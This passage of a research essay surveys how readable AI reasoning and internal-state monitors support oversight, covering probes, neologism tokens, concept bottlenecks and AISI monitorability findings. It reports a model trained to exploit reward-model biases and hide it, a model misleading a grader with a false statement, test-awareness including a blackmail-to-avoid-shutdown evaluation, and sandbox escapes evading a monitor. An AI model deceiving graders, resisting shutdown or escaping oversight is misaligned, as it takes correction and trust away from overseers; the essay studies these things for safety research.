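| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models help weaker ones least. That holds for the two GPT-OSS models but not for Kimi or DeepSeek-R1, which are also among the four most accurate. The reported correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. It is only about −0.17 when calculated from the overall ranks of the 12 models alone.

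The helpfulness scores look sound. The two small models produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. Leaving out openings that already contained the right answer changed the ranking little, so the text was not helping only by giving the answer away. The scores also gave some indication of how well a weak model could check reasoning in maths and logic, though less so for reasoning that depended on facts.

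These results do not show that reinforcement learning made the text harder to use, since the 12 models also differ in size, training data and style. To test that, researchers would have to compare versions of one model from different points in its training. A low score can also reflect lost information rather than drift, because reasoning in flawless English will score badly if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in.

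### Whether the odd text does useful work

A strange passage might contribute nothing, or it might help the model for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Each extra token gives the model another set of internal states to compute with. Hao and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler such as "..." improved answers to problems that split into many parallel parts. Unlike real working, the filler did not allow longer chains of dependent steps. A strange passage could also contain a private code, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

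Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, tested whether models can do without such passages. During reinforcement learning on maths problems, a second model edited the reasoning that had led to right answers. It deleted repetition, illegible or off-topic text, and anything written after the solution was settled. Training then favoured the edited version over the original. The table compares a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same model after training that included the edits.

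| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with edits | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 42.1% | 43.2% | 4,200 | 3,245 |
| Minerva | 29.0% | 26.9% | 2,066 | 1,629 |
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 76.8% | 2,138 | 1,514 |
| AMC2023 | 81.9% | 82.7% | 2,171 | 1,828 |
| AIME2025 | 33.0% | 32.1% | 4,831 | 4,084 |

The working became 15 to 29% shorter, and accuracy rose on three tests and fell on two. Most of the deleted text was therefore probably unnecessary, at least for a model of this size on this kind of problem. But these results combine all three kinds of deletion. If most of the deleted text was repetition, we can learn little from them about the illegible parts. A more direct test would delete only the illegible passages from unfinished working, have the model continue, and compare the effect with deleting the same amount of ordinary text.

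### What readable reasoning costs

In Wu's experiment, cleaner text used fewer tokens and reduced accuracy very little. But text thorough enough for a weaker reader tends to be longer. The reasoning of Kimi, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which all rank in the top four for helpfulness, averages between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens, while that of Gemma-3-12B, which ranks seventh, averages 686. Length does not guarantee usefulness, and none of the 12 models ranked in the top three on all five of Roytburg's measures, which also cover repetition, changes of strategy and how evenly the help is spread through the text.

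OpenAI's figures for Astra support this. Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it is shorter, omits more of the evidence and is more often empty or nearly empty. The difference mostly disappears when Astra writes more. Developers pay for every token and users wait for it, so both have an incentive to accept shorter reasoning.

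It is harder to measure how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in words. Coconut lost nearly nine points on school maths by replacing words with continuous steps, and its gain on ProsQA did not depend on those steps. The clearest advantage for continuous steps comes from small models trained from scratch on a task designed to need search. Developers who want readable reasoning can't simply penalise bad content in training, because this can make the text less informative without changing what the model does.

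### Scoring legibility

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers publish a legibility score with each new model. A language model, calibrated against human ratings, would grade samples of the new model's reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The grade would reflect whether a person who knows the language as well as the user does could follow the reasoning without help. Developers would report the average score for each type of task, using only tasks that the new model had solved.

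An earlier version of the proposal, from July, would have measured the share of reasoning tokens that belong to human language. Clipped or oddly used English could get a perfect score, since every word in "Need comply" is English. The new scale should detect such cases.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on legibility, but they define and measure it differently. Davies and Bearman found that only Google DeepMind reports legibility in the form they propose. Readers can't yet tell from the published figures whose models write more clearly.

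Even a common scale would miss things that matter to overseers. If 97.5% of samples score 4 and the rest score 0, the average is 3.9, yet the unreadable samples could all come from the same kind of risky task. The average also doesn't measure reasoning that the model never wrote down. Davies and Bearman deliberately keep readability separate from faithfulness, which they would test in other ways, so Claude's account of carrying the 1 would probably score a 4 on their scale despite being unfaithful.

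## Adding new words when no existing one fits

People can understand every word of a description and still learn nothing about how a model sorts things if none of the words match its categories. Suppose a model divides the numbers 1 to 8 into {2, 3, 5, 7} and {1, 4, 6, 8}, and people can only call a number "low" (1 to 4) or "high" (5 to 8). Each word covers two members of each group, so it provides zero bits of information about which group a number belongs to. To describe the model's grouping, someone has to introduce a new word, in this case "prime".

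### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in full for AI systems in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. The first write-up they knew of was an earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of categories that a person or system uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when a model's categories do not line up with people's. They describe the core difficulty as learning how to map between the two sets of categories.

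In one example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The AI might instead store what is at each point in space. The human terms are less detailed but still fit, and translating into them is easy because a program can find the point that holds the diamond and check which of the three terms covers it.

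Other mismatches may have no such rule. An AI might predict events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that people would not recognise as abstractions. They had no clear example of one and thought it plausible that models mostly use familiar concepts.

A mismatch can make false answers easier to learn than true ones. Suppose engineers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault in English, using cases simple enough for people to check. One possible reporter translates the AI's internal state. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both get every training question right, but if a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, only the first reports the theft. The more complicated the translation, the more likely it is that training will produce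 the second.

### The argument for new words

Christiano and colleagues want answers in terms that people already use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people should learn new terms as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. People and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one.
2. Understanding and controlling a model both require communicating concepts across that gap.
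3. Words suit this purpose because they leave out most detail, and people can combine them with other words.
4. Familiar words hide the gap, so people should coin new ones for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack.

They illustrate the last step with a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron". A new name, such as "sentiment-M", would remind researchers that the neuron may differ from human sentiment in ways they have not yet found.

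Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that AI systems' concepts differ from ours, which they support mainly with examples. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts, and it went on to win the game. Critics can reply that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap.

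Evidence from chess is mixed on whether human concepts fit what AI systems learn. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers discard information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

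A more serious objection is that people can describe anything with existing words if they use enough of them. In the number example, "2, 3, 5 or 7" can replace "prime". Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. For example, nobody could coin "houseboat" without the word "house". This is a good reason to want new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the "can't" in their title.

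Others would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits to any set of words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without understanding how the worm works. They also concede that naming a concept does not explain it. A new word is useful only if people can grasp its meaning using what they already understand.

### Teaching a model one new token

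Their method, neologism learning, creates a word that a model can use without changing the rest of the model:

1. Researchers add a token to the vocabulary and copy its starting vector from an ordinary, unrelated word.
2. They collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one that does not. To each question they add a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new token.
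3. Training adjusts only the new token's vector, to make the model favour the answers that show the concept.

In symbols, training looks for the vector e that minimises

average of L(x, y₊, y₋; e)

where x is the question with the new token in it, y₊ is the answer that shows the concept, y₋ is the other answer, and L is lower the more the model prefers y₊. Because everything else stays fixed, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent.

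An early test used a guessing game in which a model had to find a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within ten tries 69% of the time. An ordinary Gemma model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 tries. A token trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

The trained vector resembles the continuous prompts that gave misleading readings when researchers rounded them to the nearest words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead asked the model what the token means. They asked it for synonyms, and they also asked it 12 open questions and had a stronger model condense the answers into a description. They then replaced the token with the synonym or description and measured whether the model still behaved the same way.

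The table shows their results for Gemma 3 4B. Each figure is how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples was closed, so 100% means the model matches the examples.

| Concept | New token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
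| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The tokens worked well for everything except long answers, and the long descriptions were nearly as effective on average (83% compared with 92%).

### Synonyms that only a model would accept

Some of the synonyms changed the model's behaviour in ways that were hard to predict from their ordinary meanings. In an informal experiment with a token for single-sentence answers, Gemma produced the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to the training examples. The same word cut the median length for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering. Hewitt and colleagues call these words machine-only synonyms. They relied on their own judgment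 that the words were odd, and did not test how other people would interpret "a lack answer".

Many of the odd synonyms may be left over from the starting vector. The token for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Repeating the experiment with different starting words would show how much of each answer comes from training.

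The long descriptions have a different weakness: they can mislead readers. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters. This closed 127% of the gap, since gibberish also counts as wrong. But a person reading the description would expect nonsense, not a plausible falsehood. The replacement test shows that a description produces the measured behaviour, but not that a reader can learn from it what the token means.

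Most of these tokens also stand for things people can already name, such as flattery. Only two experiments came close to naming a machine concept. In the earlier paper, a token was trained to mean "good" by Gemma's own ratings. When the prompt used the token to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. It rated "extremely not good" answers, which included refusals, 3.2 on average. In the later paper, a token stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. The token succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When the goal was short answers, the examples did better, at 92% compared with 74% for the token. A new token may therefore help most when the concept is hard to convey in other ways.

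### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can also learn a machine's concept from examples, without a name for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with some of the world's best chess players.

The researchers defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses the best one. The researchers compared it with a worse continuation that AlphaZero had rejected. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, whose dot product with the activations was higher on the better continuation at each step. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the better continuation, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) on the worse one. Then v = (1, 0) works, because the dot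 products are 3 and 4 on the better continuation and 1 and 2 on the worse one.

To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
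- **Is it absent from human games?** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, using its own games and then grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Together, the filters leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The second filter provides only indirect evidence of novelty, because it measures how AlphaZero represents human games rather than what grandmasters know.

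One surviving concept is to provoke a small weakness and exploit it much later. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues offer descriptions like this but warn that they may not capture the whole concept.

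### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
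|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The ordinary standard error would be at least 0.3, given that average, the mix of gains and losses, and the fact that each change is a whole number. The published error would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gain. The gain may still be real, but the evidence is weaker than that. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts whose scores changed would show gains about 5% of the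 time.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that elite players can come closer to AlphaZero's choices after studying a few examples. It can't establish which concepts they learned, because each player had a different set, with only about four test puzzles per concept. The players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with random positions from its games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The study also didn't test whether naming the concepts would have helped.

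### Keeping the old words and measuring the rest

A developer can avoid inventing words by keeping a known vocabulary and adding a labelled remainder for everything the vocabulary leaves out. The side channel in a hybrid concept model is one such remainder. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats an ordinary concept bottleneck model as one whose remainder has size zero.

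If the parts simply add up, as in the language model of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, anyone can calculate how much each contributed to an answer. That model has more than 33,000 known concepts, as well as unnamed ones and a residual that belongs to no concept. Suppose a simpler model with one remainder decides on a loan:

| Part | Score for "approve" | Score for "reject" |
|---|---|---|
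| named concepts | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| remainder | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| total | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The model approves the loan. The remainder supplies only 7% of the points, but without it the model would have rejected the application. An explanation that listed only the named concepts would therefore point the applicant to the wrong decision. A small average remainder does not justify trusting every explanation. A more useful test is whether removing the remainder would change the answer in the case at hand.

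*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares image classifiers' answers with and without the remainder, using 170 labelled concepts. Adding the remainder changed the answer mostly when the answer from the concepts alone was uncertain and probably wrong. If this holds elsewhere, readers can rely more on the named concepts when the two answers agree, and look more closely when they differ. Cases where the remainder often determines the answer are also good places to look for a missing concept.

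The size of the remainder does not reveal what is in it. Like any side channel, it may duplicate named concepts, so a large remainder does not always mean that many words are missing. Designers disagree about how much overlap to allow. The language model's training discourages it, but *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) recommends some, so that correcting a concept also updates the remainder. With one concept score c and one remainder value r that vary together in a Gaussian pattern, the update is

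change in r = (covariance of r and c / variance of c) × change in c

If the concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the remainder, raising the score by 2 raises the remainder by 1. With no covariance, the remainder would not change, even if the correction made it out of date. With too much covariance, the remainder would mostly repeat the concept.

### The upkeep of a new word

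Readers can learn what a remainder is with almost no effort, but each new word takes work. The grandmasters needed considerable time for every puzzle, even though they were unusually well prepared. Ordinary users would need similar teaching before they could rely on a new word for a model's concept of a "good" answer. Developers would also have to test the word on people. "Lack" passed a test on two models, but nobody checked how readers understood it.

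The word then has to keep its meaning when the model changes. A trained vector works with one particular model, so after an update the developer has to test it again and perhaps retrain it. The original examples still define a word for a human concept, such as "short", but for a machine concept such as Gemma's "good", they record the old model's ratings. If the developer keeps those examples, the word may no longer describe the current model, but collecting new ones may change what the word means. Christiano and colleagues consider a familiar term with a changed meaning at least as bad as a missing one, and worse if nobody notices the change.

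## How much overseers can rely on readable representations

The harm from a missing or changed word depends on what an overseer is using the readable representation for. An engineer looking for the cause of odd behaviour can tolerate many false leads, because investigating each one will show whether it was right. But when a regulator approves a model because no warning appeared, there is no lead to investigate that could reveal a missed problem.

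| Use | What the overseer needs | Most harmful distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hypotheses | at least one lead that points to the cause | lost information, because the cause never appears among the leads |
| Detecting a known problem | an alarm that also works on unfamiliar cases | shifted meaning, because the alarm may work only on the cases someone tested |
| Correcting a model | a term that controls what it names and nothing else | leakage, because the correction misses or overwrites the extra information |
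| Certifying that a problem is absent | a term for every form the problem could take | lost information, because silence now counts as evidence |

### Detecting a known problem

Detection is the easiest of these uses to measure, because researchers can label examples and count mistakes. They can also train a probe directly on the raw activations, without a readable vocabulary, as a benchmark. Many researchers expected probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to beat that benchmark on unfamiliar data, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

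In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and trained some probes on its activations and others on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

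To imitate an engineer's choice, one study picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of data, adding feature probes to the options changed the pick to a feature probe on 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average score. Feature probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did not beat raw probes when some training labels were wrong.

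On eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Raw probes generally performed better on the changed data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The label should have specified mentions in English, but tests on English text could not have revealed this.

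Irrelevant features explained only a little of the drop in scores on shifted data. When a language model ranked eight features by relevance and the researchers removed the least relevant, those scores rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they tried, far less than the shift had lowered them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect users who want help with something harmful, a problem closer to real oversight. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some innocent prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for a word count. The shifted test used other data sets, jailbreaks the probes had not been trained on, and new innocent tasks such as finding synonyms.

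They also trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, to find out whether the dictionary had lost the relevant information.

| Measure | Familiar kinds of prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the raw probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe reads the reconstruction | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Same drop after training the dictionary further on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

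On shifted prompts, the raw probe misranked about 1 pair in 1,000, while the probe on the original dictionary's reconstructions misranked about 49. An engineer who tested only familiar prompts would have measured a loss of 0.0018 and probably thought the dictionary harmless. Probes on single features could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they also did worse than the raw probe on shifted prompts.

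Smith and colleagues can't say whether the dictionary failed to learn "harmful intent" or whether it is too complicated to express in a few concepts of any kind. The comparison is also slightly unfair to dictionaries. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed because one of the dictionary's best features responded to question marks. They cleaned the data, which presumably helped the raw probe as well.

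Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionary features to find faults in data sets. Through one feature, they noticed that AI-written texts in a data set usually ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. Another feature didn't match the official labels in a grammar data set, and a panel of three language models then judged a quarter of those labels wrong. But they could make both discoveries with raw probes too, in the first case by running the probe over a large collection of text and checking where it responded most strongly. Dictionaries are convenient for finding such faults, mainly because many of their features already have labels.

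Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. Across eight dictionary designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance improved slightly over time, but the trend was too small to be statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. When feature probes used each feature's highest value over the whole text, they beat raw probes on the last token in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when raw probes could also use the whole text. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked in 2026, another readable alternative, also usually performed worse than trained classifiers.

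A developer who has labelled examples of a problem should therefore start with a raw probe, which takes little compute, and add a readable monitor only if it catches something the probe misses. But someone has to know what to look for before training the probe.

### Finding a cause that nobody has named

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Nobody knew the cause, so no labelled data set existed for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions that a natural language autoencoder wrote for such conversations. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model replied. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply.

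The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found such examples. Some details in the descriptions were false, but this hardly mattered because the researchers had used them only to decide where to look.

The auditing exercise with the fictional Oxford study was a more demanding test. Other researchers had planted a motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about the study. The documents listed 52 things, such as chocolate in recipes, that reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) supposedly favour by mistake. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

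An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded only if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented errors of reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

Agents that could only talk to the model and read its activations through a natural language autoencoder found this root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The natural language autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

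The dictionary's training text explains much of that failure. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on text that included the invented documents. Here, both tools were trained only on general text, so the dictionary was unlikely to form a feature for such a rare idea. The verbaliser's own knowledge of the Oxford study would be a serious objection if its description were the final evidence, but an agent looking for a lead can use a correct hint whatever its source.

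Three other results limit what an auditor can expect. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did well without the autoencoder and no better with it. The autoencoder also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. When the researchers trained an autoencoder at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned specific habits but never reward models. They had chosen the successful layer because earlier work had located the concept there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model could not choose a layer this way. The experiment also tested only one planted motive.

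### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently because of it, and does not always write that it suspects one. To find the unwritten cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader read the autoencoder's description for each one. They counted the whole transcript as test-aware if even one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

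The rate of test-awareness in the descriptions was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did on only one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But descriptions of tokens right next to the passage where the model wrote about a test also did not mention one, so better sampling would not fully solve the problem.

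These rates are not estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test, because the counting rule strongly affects them. Suppose that a description wrongly refers to a test with probability f, independently for each token. With m tokens, the chance of marking an innocent transcript is

1 − (1 − f)^m

| Tokens read | Innocent transcripts marked, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
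| 200 | 18.1% |

Real descriptions from one transcript are not independent, but reading more tokens will still raise the rate even if the model doesn't change. The 5% line is also uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based it on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and the method marked two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding work could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

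Comparisons are more trustworthy because the counting rule stays the same. When the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, the measured rate rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several drops were small enough to be due to chance. A developer can reasonably use such a measure to choose the more convincing of two tests.

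Anthropic has since reported a stricter score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator reads a model's internal states and a judge rates how strongly they connect suspicion of a test to a particular choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts reached the reporting threshold, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

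### When no alarm goes off

Silence is useful evidence only if the monitor would have raised an alarm had the problem been there. Let s be the share of problem cases that a monitor catches and p the share of transcripts with the problem. If the monitor raises no alarm on n independent transcripts, the largest value of p that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% level is

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

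If a monitor that catches every instance of a problem flags none in 300 transcripts, the problem could still occur in up to 1.0% of transcripts. That limit rises to 2.0% if the monitor catches half the instances, and to 10% if it catches one in ten. If nobody knows what share the monitor catches, the lack of flags sets no limit on how often the problem occurs.

Developers usually estimate s from examples they have planted or collected, so the estimate applies only to problems that resemble those examples. The "living room" feature would have had a high s on English text. In the audit experiment, the sparse autoencoder's s for the idea of reward-model bias was close to zero, and an overseer could not have discovered this from its list of features. In such a case, collecting more transcripts that show no sign of the problem doesn't help. Certification therefore also needs other evidence, such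 as what the model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

### Hiding gender behind concepts

In March 2026, Tong and colleagues reported that concept layers meant to hide gender reduced bias only marginally. The idea was to correct unfairness directly by leaving gender off the list of concepts, so that the predictor couldn't use it.

Leakage is one possible reason, since a graded score for "apron" or "necktie" can also carry information the encoder picked up about the person wearing it. But concepts without leakage can reveal gender too. Suppose nine yes/no concepts each predict gender correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a vote among all nine is right 90% of the time. A list of the nine concepts would look harmless because none of them mentions gender.

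Developers can separate the two causes by training one probe to predict gender from the rounded concept values and another to predict it from the graded scores. Any success with the rounded values comes from the concepts themselves, and the improvement with graded scores is leakage. If the probes were 90% and 97% accurate, rounding would remove only the seven-point difference. To make gender harder to predict than that, developers would have to drop or replace some concepts, which would probably make the model less accurate. A probe shows only that the predictor has access to information about gender, so a fairness check should also compare the model's errors for men and women.

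### Whether readers notice wrong answers

Readable terms protect people only if they notice when the terms or the answers are wrong. Students lost trust in a bad classifier after they saw LIME's explanations highlight snow. This was the intended effect, but other experiments have found the opposite.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Working with the system improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

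In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate flat prices with help from a model. Participants who could see the model's few inputs and the weight of each were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at spotting its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the flat's odd features.

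Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In harder mazes, people were less likely to accept the AI's answers blindly when an explanation made them easy to check. This fits the husky experiment, where anybody could see the snow in the picture.

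None of these studies tested descriptions of a language model's activations. Such descriptions are harder to check than a maze, especially when they concern the model's plans or suspicions. If the pattern holds, overseers will be most likely to over-trust the descriptions that matter most to them. Showing the measured error rate beside each description might help, though nobody seems to have tested this on professional overseers.

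### The state of oversight in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how long people will be able to do this. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that current methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in text and internal states that people can interpret. The researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

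One of the proposed fallbacks is reading internal states. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) reports that simple probes have begun to appear in production, while more advanced methods are still experimental and not ready for broad safety-critical use. That assessment fits the detection results above, in which the simplest tool was also the most reliable.

By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties needed for monitoring were weakening, some faster than expected. The accompanying post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved some maths problems that would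 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% therefore measures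 what the model can do against a weak defence, not how often it escapes in use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to get harder to monitor as models improve. Overseers will then need internal readings more, and will need to know how far they can trust each one.

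### Checking one monitor

Suppose a developer wants to know when a coding agent is trying to mislead the program that grades its work. Claude Mythos Preview did this during training when it used a macro that its instructions forbade and added a line stating that it had used none. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. The developer builds a monitor that describes 50 activations from each transcript and raises an alarm if any description mentions misleading a grader. The developer also collects some honest transcripts, 100 transcripts with familiar kinds of trick, and 100 with new kinds. The figures below are invented to show how the checks work.

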